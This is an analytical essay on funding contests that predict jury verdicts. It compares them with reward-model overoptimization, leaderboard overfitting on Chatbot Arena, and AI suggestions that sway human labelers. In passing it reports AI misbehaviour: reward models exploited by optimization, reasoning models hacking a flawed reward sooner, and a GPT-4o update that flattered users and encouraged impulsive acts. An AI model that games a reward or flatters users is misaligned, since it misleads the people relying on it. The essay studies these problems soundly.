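Another entrant used a graph neural network, which estimates each repository's score partly from the repositories that jurors compared it with. The network reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but earned no points on the final one, and the entrant concluded that it had overfitted. The final test used the same jurors, so anything the network had learned about their stable habits should still have helped. The drop suggests that it had learned chance features of particular verdicts.

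Gasquez asked nine language models to compare repositories and fitted weights to their 612 comparisons. These weights held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the time he competed, and adding the jurors' own comparisons did not improve the score. The models never saw the jurors' verdicts, so they could not have learned from them that one juror was enthusiastic about compilers. They could still share the jurors' general biases, because they were trained on much of the same public writing about Ethereum that the jurors had read. Gasquez could also see his public score while choosing which versions to keep.

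He found that a plain fit to the training verdicts would also have reached the top three, though he warns that it gives no information about repositories outside the data. Even the best such fit is loose. One entrant's squared-error fit to 374 comparisons had a mean squared error of 4.22 on the natural-log scale, so it was typically off by a factor of about 8. Much of that error came from disagreement, exaggeration and noise that no single list of weights could match.

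An entrant called Ash combined a simple pairwise fit with a machine-learning model that used data on jurors and repositories. In 2026, Ash summed up the lesson of the earlier round as "conservative beat complex" in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

Ash's own 2026 entry seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence of how well juror emulation works beyond the three repositories that the public leaderboard scored. A model built from 22 features of the code and its dependencies had an error of 0.36 on that leaderboard. When a language model instead emulated a juror and divided the credit directly, the error fell to 0.075. By then, however, the organizers had published the jury's weights for the three repositories. Ash had studied them to see where the earlier model went wrong and had written prompts that explained why. Another entrant copied the published weights, and the error fell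 almost to zero. Only the private verdicts can test whether juror emulation works on the other 80 repositories.

### Predicting Supreme Court justices

The US Supreme Court has a much longer voting record than any funding jury. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model to predict each justice's vote from lower-court decisions, legal briefs and the justices' questions at oral argument. The data covered about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. The model trained on the 2010 to 2023 terms and predicted the 2024 term. Stiglitz held out a whole term instead of splitting the cases at random because cases heard in the same year share influences, such as the public mood, that a model could pick up from a random split. Verdicts from one funding round may share influences in the same way.

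The model predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes correctly. Always predicting that the Court would reverse the lower court would have been right for 65% of votes and 73% of cases. The model's improvement over that baseline comes from facts about the cases as well as the justices, so it doesn't measure only the justices' personal leanings.

The model's accuracy ranged from 67% for Justice Alito to 86% for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but much of that range reflects how often each justice votes to reverse. The published error rates imply that Jackson voted to reverse in about 73% of cases and Alito in about 56%. The model therefore beat a rule of always predicting reversal by about 13 points for Jackson and 11 for Alito.

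Some of its mistakes look like those of an entrant that has learned a juror's leanings but not the reasons behind them. In *Thompson v. United States*, the model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold a conviction for making false statements to a federal agency, but both voted to reverse it. Stiglitz suggests that the model relied on their usual skepticism toward criminal defendants, while the justices followed the text of the law, which covers false statements but not statements that are misleading without being false.

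### How long sparse data will protect the jury

So far, having little data on each juror seems to have made Deep Funding's individual jurors hard to exploit. The median juror in Gasquez's data made 12 comparisons, while the longest-serving justices in Stiglitz's data cast several hundred votes. Entrants who tried to use juror habits did no better than those who fitted the pooled verdicts or ignored them.

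This protection could wear off quickly if the same people keep serving. In the running example, suppose an entrant knows the pool's average and has m earlier verdicts that reveal the same leaning in one juror. If the leanings and the noise are bell-shaped, the expected squared error on that juror's next verdict is

0.25 + 1 / (1/0.35 + m/0.25)

The error is 0.60 with no earlier verdicts, 0.40 after one, 0.32 after three and 0.27 after twelve. A juror whose 12 comparisons cover ten kinds of software reveals each leaning only about once. Three rounds would reveal each leaning three or four times, but having to submit a single list of weights would still limit how much an entrant could gain.

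New jurors are a safer test, but perhaps not by much if they resemble earlier ones. Justice Jackson joined the Supreme Court in 2022, so the model had only two terms of her votes, little more than a hundred, yet it predicted her votes as well as any other justice's. It may have learned much about her from colleagues who vote like her. An entrant could similarly treat a new juror who builds compilers like the compiler builders in earlier rounds.

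Models also imitate jurors better when trained on real verdicts. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) found that general-purpose language models repeatedly failed to reproduce mock jurors' judgments, but an open-source model trained on mock-juror data did significantly better. Funders may build such models themselves. *Silicon Reviewers* (Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj) proposes training AI agents on past grant evaluations to behave like expert panels, so that funders can test new funding rules before spending real money. A model good enough for that purpose would also be useful to an entrant.

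Sparse data does much less to stop entrants from learning a bias that jurors share, because every juror's verdicts are evidence about it. The originality entrant learned the jury's average from a single all-zeros entry. Gasquez's 2026 entry used text descriptions of the repositories to extend patterns in the public comparisons to projects that no juror had compared. This is a sensible way to apply a few verdicts to 98 repositories, but if the jurors overrate famous projects, the method would extend that bias too.

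## How this compares with reward-model overoptimization

AI companies have trained models on human approval for years, and some of those models got worse while their scores kept improving. Researchers call this overoptimization, which means raising a stand-in measure until what it stands for stops improving or declines. A funding contest also rewards models for agreeing with people, so its designers can learn from this history, though some of the lessons don't apply.

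### How a reward model works

To train a chatbot on human preferences, a developer first asks people to compare pairs of its responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a score. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score millions of responses that nobody has read.

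Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n responses to the same question and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods favor responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training against it would reward a chatbot for apologizing even when it had done nothing wrong.

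### An experiment with a model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with real people would take an enormous number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

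The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to one proxy was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34.

To describe the pattern, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard they had optimized. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's responses have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in the gold score:

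- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gives these gains:

| Responses to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
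|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It still predicted the gold scores well, which is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted to data they had already seen.

Scarce data made the proxies much worse. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Larger proxies also held up better under optimization.

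### What later research changed

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two limits the gain. A developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing early, because going further mostly exploits the proxy's errors. Extra data also has sharply diminishing returns. If the gain grew exactly as √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

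In experiments over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the formula closely fitted the peak gold scores, although plain log M did about as well for the smallest proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. In their theory, the process is like picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The theory assumes the noise has no consistent direction, so it does not cover a shared bias.

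The rise and fall also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using rubrics, or checklists for grading answers. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a decline after the initial improvement is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods.

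The 2022 evidence that more capable models don't exploit a proxy any faster now looks less secure. Gao and colleagues saw about the same amount of overoptimization in language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gave models a deliberately flawed reward and found that those that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner, although the others caught up.

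### The missing loop

An entrant in a funding contest corresponds to the reward model, since both learn to predict human judgments and then score items that people haven't judged. The two procedures use those scores differently.

| Stage | Training a chatbot | Funding contest |
|---|---|---|
| People judge | Pairs of responses | Pairs of projects |
| A model learns to predict them | The reward model | Each entrant's model |
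| The model scores new items | Responses written to score well | Projects that already exist |
| The scores have an effect | Training produces responses that score even higher | The funder pays the projects |

A chatbot trained against a reward model that overrates apologies soon apologizes constantly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses that had drifted away from anything in the reward model's training data. The list of projects can't drift in this way because it is fixed, and an entrant that overrates compilers can't add more of them.

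A contest can still produce a rise and fall. In the running example, the considered judgment is that a compiler matters 1.5 times as much as a wallet library, while the average juror says 2.25. Suppose that an entrant starts by rating the two equally and gradually raises the compiler to fit the verdicts:

| Forecast | Expected squared error against a new verdict | Squared distance from considered judgment |
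|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.26 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 times | 0.76 | 0 |
| 2.25 times | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The entrant's score improves all the way down the table. Its accuracy peaks in the middle row and then returns to where it started.

The damage is limited, however, because an entrant that predicts the pool perfectly makes only the pool's mistakes. Gao's best-of-n curve has no such limit and eventually falls below zero. An entrant can do worse than the jurors on projects that no juror has judged, by exaggerating the jurors' bias, but it has no incentive to look for the projects where its own errors are largest, as the projects' maintainers do.

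### Tuning to a public leaderboard

Repeated submissions to a public leaderboard bring back some of the optimization pressure, because entrants tend to keep any change that raises their score, including changes that only fit noise in the public verdicts.

Suppose that an entrant tries 50 small changes with no real merit, each of which moves the public score up or down at random by about 1 point. Picking the single best change gains about 2 points. Keeping every change that helped gains about 20, if the effects add up. The private score should not improve in either case. (These figures are invented, and a small set of public verdicts would run out of independent quirks to exploit.)

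In the 2025 Deep Funding contest, the team from Bhutan fitted its first submission to the validation data. The team writes in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that this put it straight at the top of the leaderboard, and that it was surprised nobody else had tried it. Another team, the Omniacs, admitted to overfitting on the leaderboard, which one reviewer called a "sin". The reviewers still gave the Omniacs one of the five $2,000 prizes for write-ups, which did not depend on how well a model performed.

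A private test set exposes this kind of tuning if entrants see their private scores only once, but it doesn't expose tuning to tastes that the whole pool shares.

Both problems came up in a dispute over the voting website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. To see how much scores could differ by chance, they submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

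Arena replied that the gap between the two copies was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by about 100 points. The size of that effect, it argued, depended on a variance the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived.

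Arena's figure is plausible. A score based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation is harder to interpret, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both sides can be right about the identical copies, because the gap between their scores was noise and a company allowed to publish only the higher score would still have benefited from it.

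The software developer Simon Willison complained that an earlier response from Arena had skipped the most interesting point, that companies could test dozens of models and quietly retract all but the best. Arena says it is good for companies to find their best models this way. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

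Fresh votes remove luck, but they do not show whether a model has improved or has learned what Arena's voters like. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data. When the share from Arena rose from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. That is a fair objection to the number. Even so, Arena's claim that any sizable boost must come from "substantial model improvements" assumes that whatever pleases its voters is an improvement. (Many of Singh's coauthors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

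### Picking the winner from many entrants

Organizers also add optimization pressure when they choose the entry with the best score. Even if no entrant has tuned to anything, the winning score probably reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose 20 entrants compete, and quality and luck each account for half the variance in their scores. If we measure scores in standard deviations of quality, with the average entrant at zero, quality and luck each have a variance of 1, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. If scores follow a bell curve and the entrants are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.41 × 1.87 = 2.64.

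Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of this is real. With averages of zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(luck))

Half of 2.64 is 1.32, so the winner is only half as far above average as it appears. Other numbers of entrants give the same proportion:

| Entrants | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
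| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The winner's quality still rises with the number of entrants, so an organizer gains from attracting more of them, provided nobody treats a score of 3.55 as a measure of quality. Selection on luck exaggerates the winner's lead but doesn't make the winner worse, so it can't explain a decline like the one in the gold scores.

Adding entrants exaggerates the winning score less when they resemble one another, as real entrants often do. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead must be to count as evidence of a better model when a company has secretly tried several versions. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. In a funding contest, twenty entrants who all fit the same few hundred comparisons with similar formulas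 will share much of their luck. Their similarity reduces the exaggeration but also gives the funder less variety to choose from.

Organizers can use their own data to estimate how much the top score is exaggerated. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw a random subset of a test's questions, re-rank the models on it and measure how much the new winner's score exceeds that model's score on the full test. They then scale the result to the size of the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, this correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction.

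They also checked the method by ranking models on half of the questions and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. This error comes from chance differences between questions, so keeping the test private does not remove it. A funder using the method should draw jurors at random and keep each juror's verdicts together, instead of drawing single verdicts, because verdicts from the same juror aren't independent.

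Some entrants will submit copies of an entry to get more chances at a lucky score. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that copying a model in this way can help a company on a site like Arena, even when all voters have the same preferences. They propose that companies rank their own models. If the votes put a company's models in a different order, every model involved in the disagreement gets the lowest of their scores, so a copy can't gain much from a lucky score. A contest could also ask builders with several entries to rank them, although Hays and colleagues proved their result for votes between AI models, not for predictions of a jury's weights.

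In the 20-entrant example, everything in a score except luck counts as quality. But skill at predicting the jurors' biases also raises a score against ordinary verdicts. Suppose that quality, this skill and luck are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The winner of 20 then has an expected score of 3.23, with 1.08 coming from each source. Rescoring the winner on fresh verdicts from the same pool removes the contribution from luck and lowers the expected score to 2.16, half of which comes from skill at predicting bias.

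### When projects adapt to what wins

After a round pays out, maintainers can find out what the winning models rewarded. This was easy in the 2025 pilot because builders had to publish their methods to qualify for a prize. If the winning model counts GitHub stars, a maintainer can ask users for stars. If it counts the programs that depend on a package, the maintainer can split a project into several packages that depend on one another.

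This restores the loop that the contest lacked, with the projects taking the chatbot's place. Star counts may be a reasonable guide to a project's importance while nobody is trying to raise them. The entrant learned from projects whose star counts nobody was trying to raise, so its scores become less reliable as maintainers respond.

AI developers already behave this way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how developers shift their investments toward what a preference-based leaderboard rewards. It discusses work by Donahue and Raghavan, who find that ranking models by win rate can encourage developers to make similar products, while some weighted versions of the win rate encourage specialization. A funder may likewise end up funding more of the kinds of projects juries like and fewer of the obscure ones that other projects rely on.

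Maintainers could also try to influence the jurors. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites research in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive, so that people accepted their wrong answers more often. A project's website can also become more persuasive. If that leads jurors to overrate the project, even a perfect prediction of their verdicts would be too high.

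The months between funding rounds give maintainers time to respond, but they also let organizers collect new verdicts. Gao and colleagues analyzed the equivalent for chatbots, where developers retrain the reward model on fresh judgments as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Fresh verdicts would help a funder notice that stars no longer indicate importance, but they would not help with a project that has become better at impressing jurors.

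### Mistakes by the model and mistakes by people

Some failures of reward models come from the models themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested models on five features of AI responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. In the test pairs, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices on average (−0.12) and a clearer positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

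The reward models seem to have exaggerated modest patterns in their training data. When only one of two responses in that data used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then trained the models on extra examples that penalized each feature, which reduced conflict with the human majority to 32.5%. The correction went too far in places, and conflict over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

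A funding contest has a good defense against this type of failure because human verdicts decide the ranking. An entrant that rates jargon more highly than the jurors do will predict their verdicts badly and lose to one that doesn't. Comparing contests with reward models is misleading if it suggests that a learned proxy decides the ranking.

The defense fails when people's approval is itself a poor guide. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been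 limiting flattery.

The problem got through testing because the tests had a similar weakness. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision. Organizers of a funding contest would make the same mistake if they trained entrants on quick verdicts, tested them on more quick verdicts and ignored a few careful reviewers who objected to the result.

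Gao's experiment could not have revealed this problem, because the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture another source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels people give and what they intend. Even their riddle shows that a standard can be wrong, since the answer in the best of 30,000 responses was a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

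A jury's ordinary verdicts are the labels and its considered judgment is the standard, so this uncaptured mismatch is the main concern. It also limits what funders can borrow from reward-model research. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons, for example, applies to models that learn to judge text from scratch, whereas a Deep Funding entrant could need only a few hundred because it had to produce only 45 scores. More data and larger models bring a reward model closer to its labels, which in a contest are the jury's verdicts, biases included. Stopping early could help, since the entrant in the compiler example was most accurate at 1.5. But Gao and colleagues could see where to stop because they had the gold scores. A funder needs at least some considered judgments to find that point, because the entrant's score against ordinary verdicts keeps improving beyond it.

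## How to word the question and what to show jurors

An entrant can't learn a bias that isn't in the verdicts, so the first place to remove bias is the question jurors are asked. In Deep Funding's 2025 trial, nobody told jurors what made one repository more "valuable" to Ethereum than another, or what size of multiplier was typical.

Allan Niemerg gave a language model clearer instructions for comparing the software that each repository depends on. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he told it to consider how much of the repository's functionality relied on each dependency, what would break without it, how hard it would be to replace, how much work it had saved, and how much of the task it did by itself. The model also had to make the strongest case for each side before choosing, and he gave it a guide to scale, from 2–5 times for similar dependencies up to 10,000 times for extreme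 cases. Similar instructions could help human jurors, but any list of criteria builds in the organizers' view of what matters, so jurors should have a chance to object to the list before they use it.

### Why the multipliers look inflated

The trial's median multiplier was 5, but the fitted weights implied 1.8, so Niemerg concluded that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of about 3.

Some of that gap could come from disagreement instead. A stated multiplier is never below 1, because the juror first picks a winner and then says how many times more it matters. Opposite answers can therefore each be large but cancel when combined. Suppose everyone who compares two projects answers 5 without exaggerating, but 72% favor one project and 28% favor the other. Two randomly chosen jurors would pick different winners about 40% of the time, as jurors did in the trial. The average log-ratio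 across all the jurors would imply a multiplier of only about 2.

A juror's own answers are better evidence of exaggeration. In an invented example, a juror believes A matters 4 times as much as B, and B twice as much as C.

| Juror's habit | A over B | B over C | A over C | A's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accurately | 4 | 2 | 8 | 73% |
| Triples every multiplier | 12 | 6 | 24 | 87% |
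| Stretches every log-ratio by half | 8 | 2.8 | 22.6 | 86% |

The juror who triples every multiplier contradicts themselves, because 12 times 6 is 72, not 24. But the juror who stretches every log-ratio stays consistent (8 times 2.8 is about 22.6) and moves almost as much money. Checking for contradictions can catch only the tripling, so organizers also need to give jurors a better sense of the scale.

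The trial's app accepted any multiplier from 1 to 1,024 (*deepfunding jury analysis*, 2025), so the juror who rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix was within the allowed range.

Multipliers may also be less stable than choices. When two jurors compared the same pair of general software dependencies, the slower juror usually gave a smaller multiplier but rarely picked a different project. For the core Ethereum projects, extra time made no consistent difference. This evidence is weak because it compares different people and infers their thinking time from the gaps between votes. *deepfunding jury analysis* recommends more and faster decisions based on this evidence, but there was no independent measure of which decisions were good.

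### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

American courts sometimes ask jurors to set punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to any compensation for the victim. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards were erratic.

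Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) describe the experiment in more detail in *Assessing Punitive Damages*. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each of them ten personal injury cases. One group rated the defendant's outrageousness from 0 to 6, another rated the appropriate punishment from 0 to 6, and a third set an award in dollars. The researchers then assembled random juries on a computer, took each jury's median answer, and measured how well the answers from one set of juries predicted those from another across 28 versions of the cases.

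| Jurors' answer | Correlation between juries of 12 | Correlation between juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Asking jurors directly for a dollar amount added more noise than information. In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the 95% range for a jury's award ran from $500,000 to $15 million. One jury's punishment ratings predicted another jury's dollar awards better than the first jury's own awards did, with a correlation of 0.51 instead of 0.42.

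Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, blames "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point that gives the numbers on a scale a shared meaning. People who rate the loudness of noises on a scale with no upper limit disagree widely, but they agree much more once they have a reference noise. A juror who must invent a personal scale for dollars, or for multipliers, also lacks a reference point.

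The comparison with Deep Funding has limits. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithms of punitive awards are fairly predictable, and object that defendants have to pay in dollars. Deep Funding already averages logarithms, which tames some of the noise, though it also pays in dollars. The mock jurors also agreed on the order of the cases, which ranged from nearly blameless to appalling. Deep Funding's jurors often disagree about which of two projects matters more, and a better scale can't settle that. (The oil company Exxon funded the punitive damages study.)

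### Five ways to ask

Every format has to get the size of the differences from somewhere.

| Format | Where the size of the differences comes from | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | How often jurors agree | Treats agreement as importance |
| Multiplier | Each juror's private scale | Exaggeration and extreme answers |
| Multiplier with reference examples | The organizers' examples | Examples pull the answers toward them |
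| Ranks with a fixed distribution | The organizers' curve | The curve decides most of the allocation |
| Multiplier, then a view of the implied shares | The juror's reaction to the shares | Jurors adjust answers to help favorites |

Gasquez favors plain choices, where jurors say only which project matters more, because asking "how much better" makes answers depend on the order of the questions and on each juror's scale. A formula can still turn these choices into weights. If 75% of jurors prefer a compiler to a wallet library, the odds are 3 to 1, so the formula gives the compiler 3 times the weight. But if every juror thinks the compiler matters very slightly more, they all choose it, and the formula makes its weight infinitely larger than the library's. Plain choices work best for picking between entrants' models, where organizers only need to know whose weights agree with more verdicts.

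The organizers of the current round kept the multiplier for the opposite reason. They feared "peanut butter spreads", in which money is divided too evenly, and thought these would reward projects that split into several repositories. If ten repositories each receive 10% and one of them splits into three, dividing the money equally among the twelve gives the three pieces 25%. With a multiplier, a juror can say that each piece matters only a third as much as the original did. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* nevertheless suggests a pilot with plain choices.

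Showing jurors reference examples is the most direct remedy for a missing modulus, the shared reference point that anchors a scale. Sunstein and colleagues suggested having a jury rank its case among a set of example cases, then converting that ranking into dollars with a formula based on the whole population's judgments. A funder could similarly show jurors three familiar pairs with the multipliers a careful panel had settled on, perhaps 1.5, 5 and 50.

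The examples might also act as anchors, numbers that pull people's answers toward them. In an experiment that Sunstein and colleagues describe, the amount the plaintiff demanded affected the jurors' awards, probably for this reason. Organizers can check by giving half the jurors examples with larger multipliers. If those jurors' own multipliers rise in proportion, the examples are setting the scale, and the organizers need to justify the ones they choose.

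Gasquez also proposes fixing the distribution in advance and asking jurors only for ranks, so that exaggerated multipliers have no effect. The organizers could use Zipf's law, under which the second repository receives half as much as the first, the third receives a third as much, and so on. But the choice of curve strongly affects the payouts. With 98 repositories and $350,000, the top repository would get 19% of the money, or about $68,000, and the last would get about $700. The market leader had only 3.3% at the time of the organizers' status report. First place would also pay about $34,000 more than second, even if the two were nearly tied, so small ranking errors would shift the most money at the top, where most of it goes.

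Jurors also cannot rank 98 repositories directly. When Niemerg asked them for the least valuable one, they found the question uncomfortable and difficult because they had to scan the whole list, so he dropped it. Finding a project of similar value to a given one was harder than comparing random pairs. Ranks would have to come from many small comparisons or from the entrants' models.

Finally, the app could show jurors what their answers imply. Sunstein argues that people who judge cases one category at a time produce patterns they would reject if they saw them. The pilot's jurors did object when the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals received 30%. A juror who sees that an answer of 999 gives Solidity a quarter of the money can decide whether to keep that answer.

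Implied shares also depend on the other verdicts and on the choice between squared and Huber loss. Calculating the shares from the juror's own answers at least avoids revealing what other jurors think. The app should record the juror's answers before and after they see the shares, because a juror who raises only the shares of projects they work on is probably not correcting a mistake.

Asking jurors for a multiplier, with reference examples, and then showing them the shares it implies seems best when their verdicts will be used to set the weights. Asking for a plain choice is safer when the verdicts will only be used to choose between models.

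### What the Verdict app shows

Verdict, Niemerg's app for the current round, gives jurors much more help than the trial did. It shows an AI-written summary of each project and a recommendation from an AI model, Nalla-1, with a winner, a multiplier and a short explanation. One juror called the summaries "the BEST part of the app", and others felt more confident about projects they barely knew.

The wording of the summaries reflects each project's estimated rank as well as facts about the project. The language model had at first written promotional boilerplate that made every project sound important, so Niemerg gave it the estimated ranks, taken from weights Gasquez had published, and four examples of how to write about projects of different rank. The resulting summaries were more matter-of-fact (for example, one project "accounts for 41% of execution clients").

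Nalla-1 used the same weights. Niemerg gave it the comparison those weights implied for each pair and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. A juror who finds that the summary supports the recommendation might take this as independent confirmation, even though both came largely from the same ranking. The list from which jurors pick their three favorite repositories was also sorted by estimated value, and one juror noticed that the repositories at the top got more attention. Niemerg intended this, because the top projects receive the most money.

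The verdicts collected this way will settle the round's markets, so if jurors lean toward the recommendations, a model whose weights resemble Gasquez's will score better whether or not those weights are right. Gasquez is an entrant himself, and Niemerg invited other builders from earlier contests to supply models for the app, though none had done so when he wrote. An entrant whose model advised the jurors would be influencing the verdicts used to score that entrant.

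The feedback loop is stronger for dependencies, because AI-generated weights set both the market's opening prices and the starting values in the maintainers' table. A maintainer with 70 dependencies might correct the weights of 4 to 7. At least 90% of the entries would then match the AI's, apart from rescaling, without the maintainer having considered each one.

But the corrections were not trivial. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* compared the AI's starting weights with the jury's published weights for three repositories and found absolute differences that summed to 1.037, so on average about a sixth of each repository's weight moved from one dependency to another. In one repository, three dependencies ended up with exactly 20% each and a fourth with 10%, which look like numbers a person typed. The AI's influence is probably strongest on the many small dependencies that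 nobody edited.

### How suggestions change people's answers

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much showing labelers AI suggestions can inflate a model's apparent accuracy. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided and others saw labels suggested by an AI model.

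| | Unaided | With the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's accuracy score against the crowd | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's accuracy score against the crowd | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and only the human labels used as the standard had changed. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and telling them that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect.

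When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. Judged by agreement alone, the jury would have seemed to improve. GPT-4 and Llama also resembled each other more than either resembled the unaided crowd, so showing jurors a recommendation from one language model may raise the scores of entrants who use a different one.

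Crowdworkers who label unfamiliar conversations may be easier to sway than Ethereum developers. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 12 people with teaching experience, who rated 12 teaching videos unaided and then again with an AI's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The raters caught 44% of these errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They seldom changed their own ratings, possibly because they had committed to them before seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of their ratings where the AI was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error.

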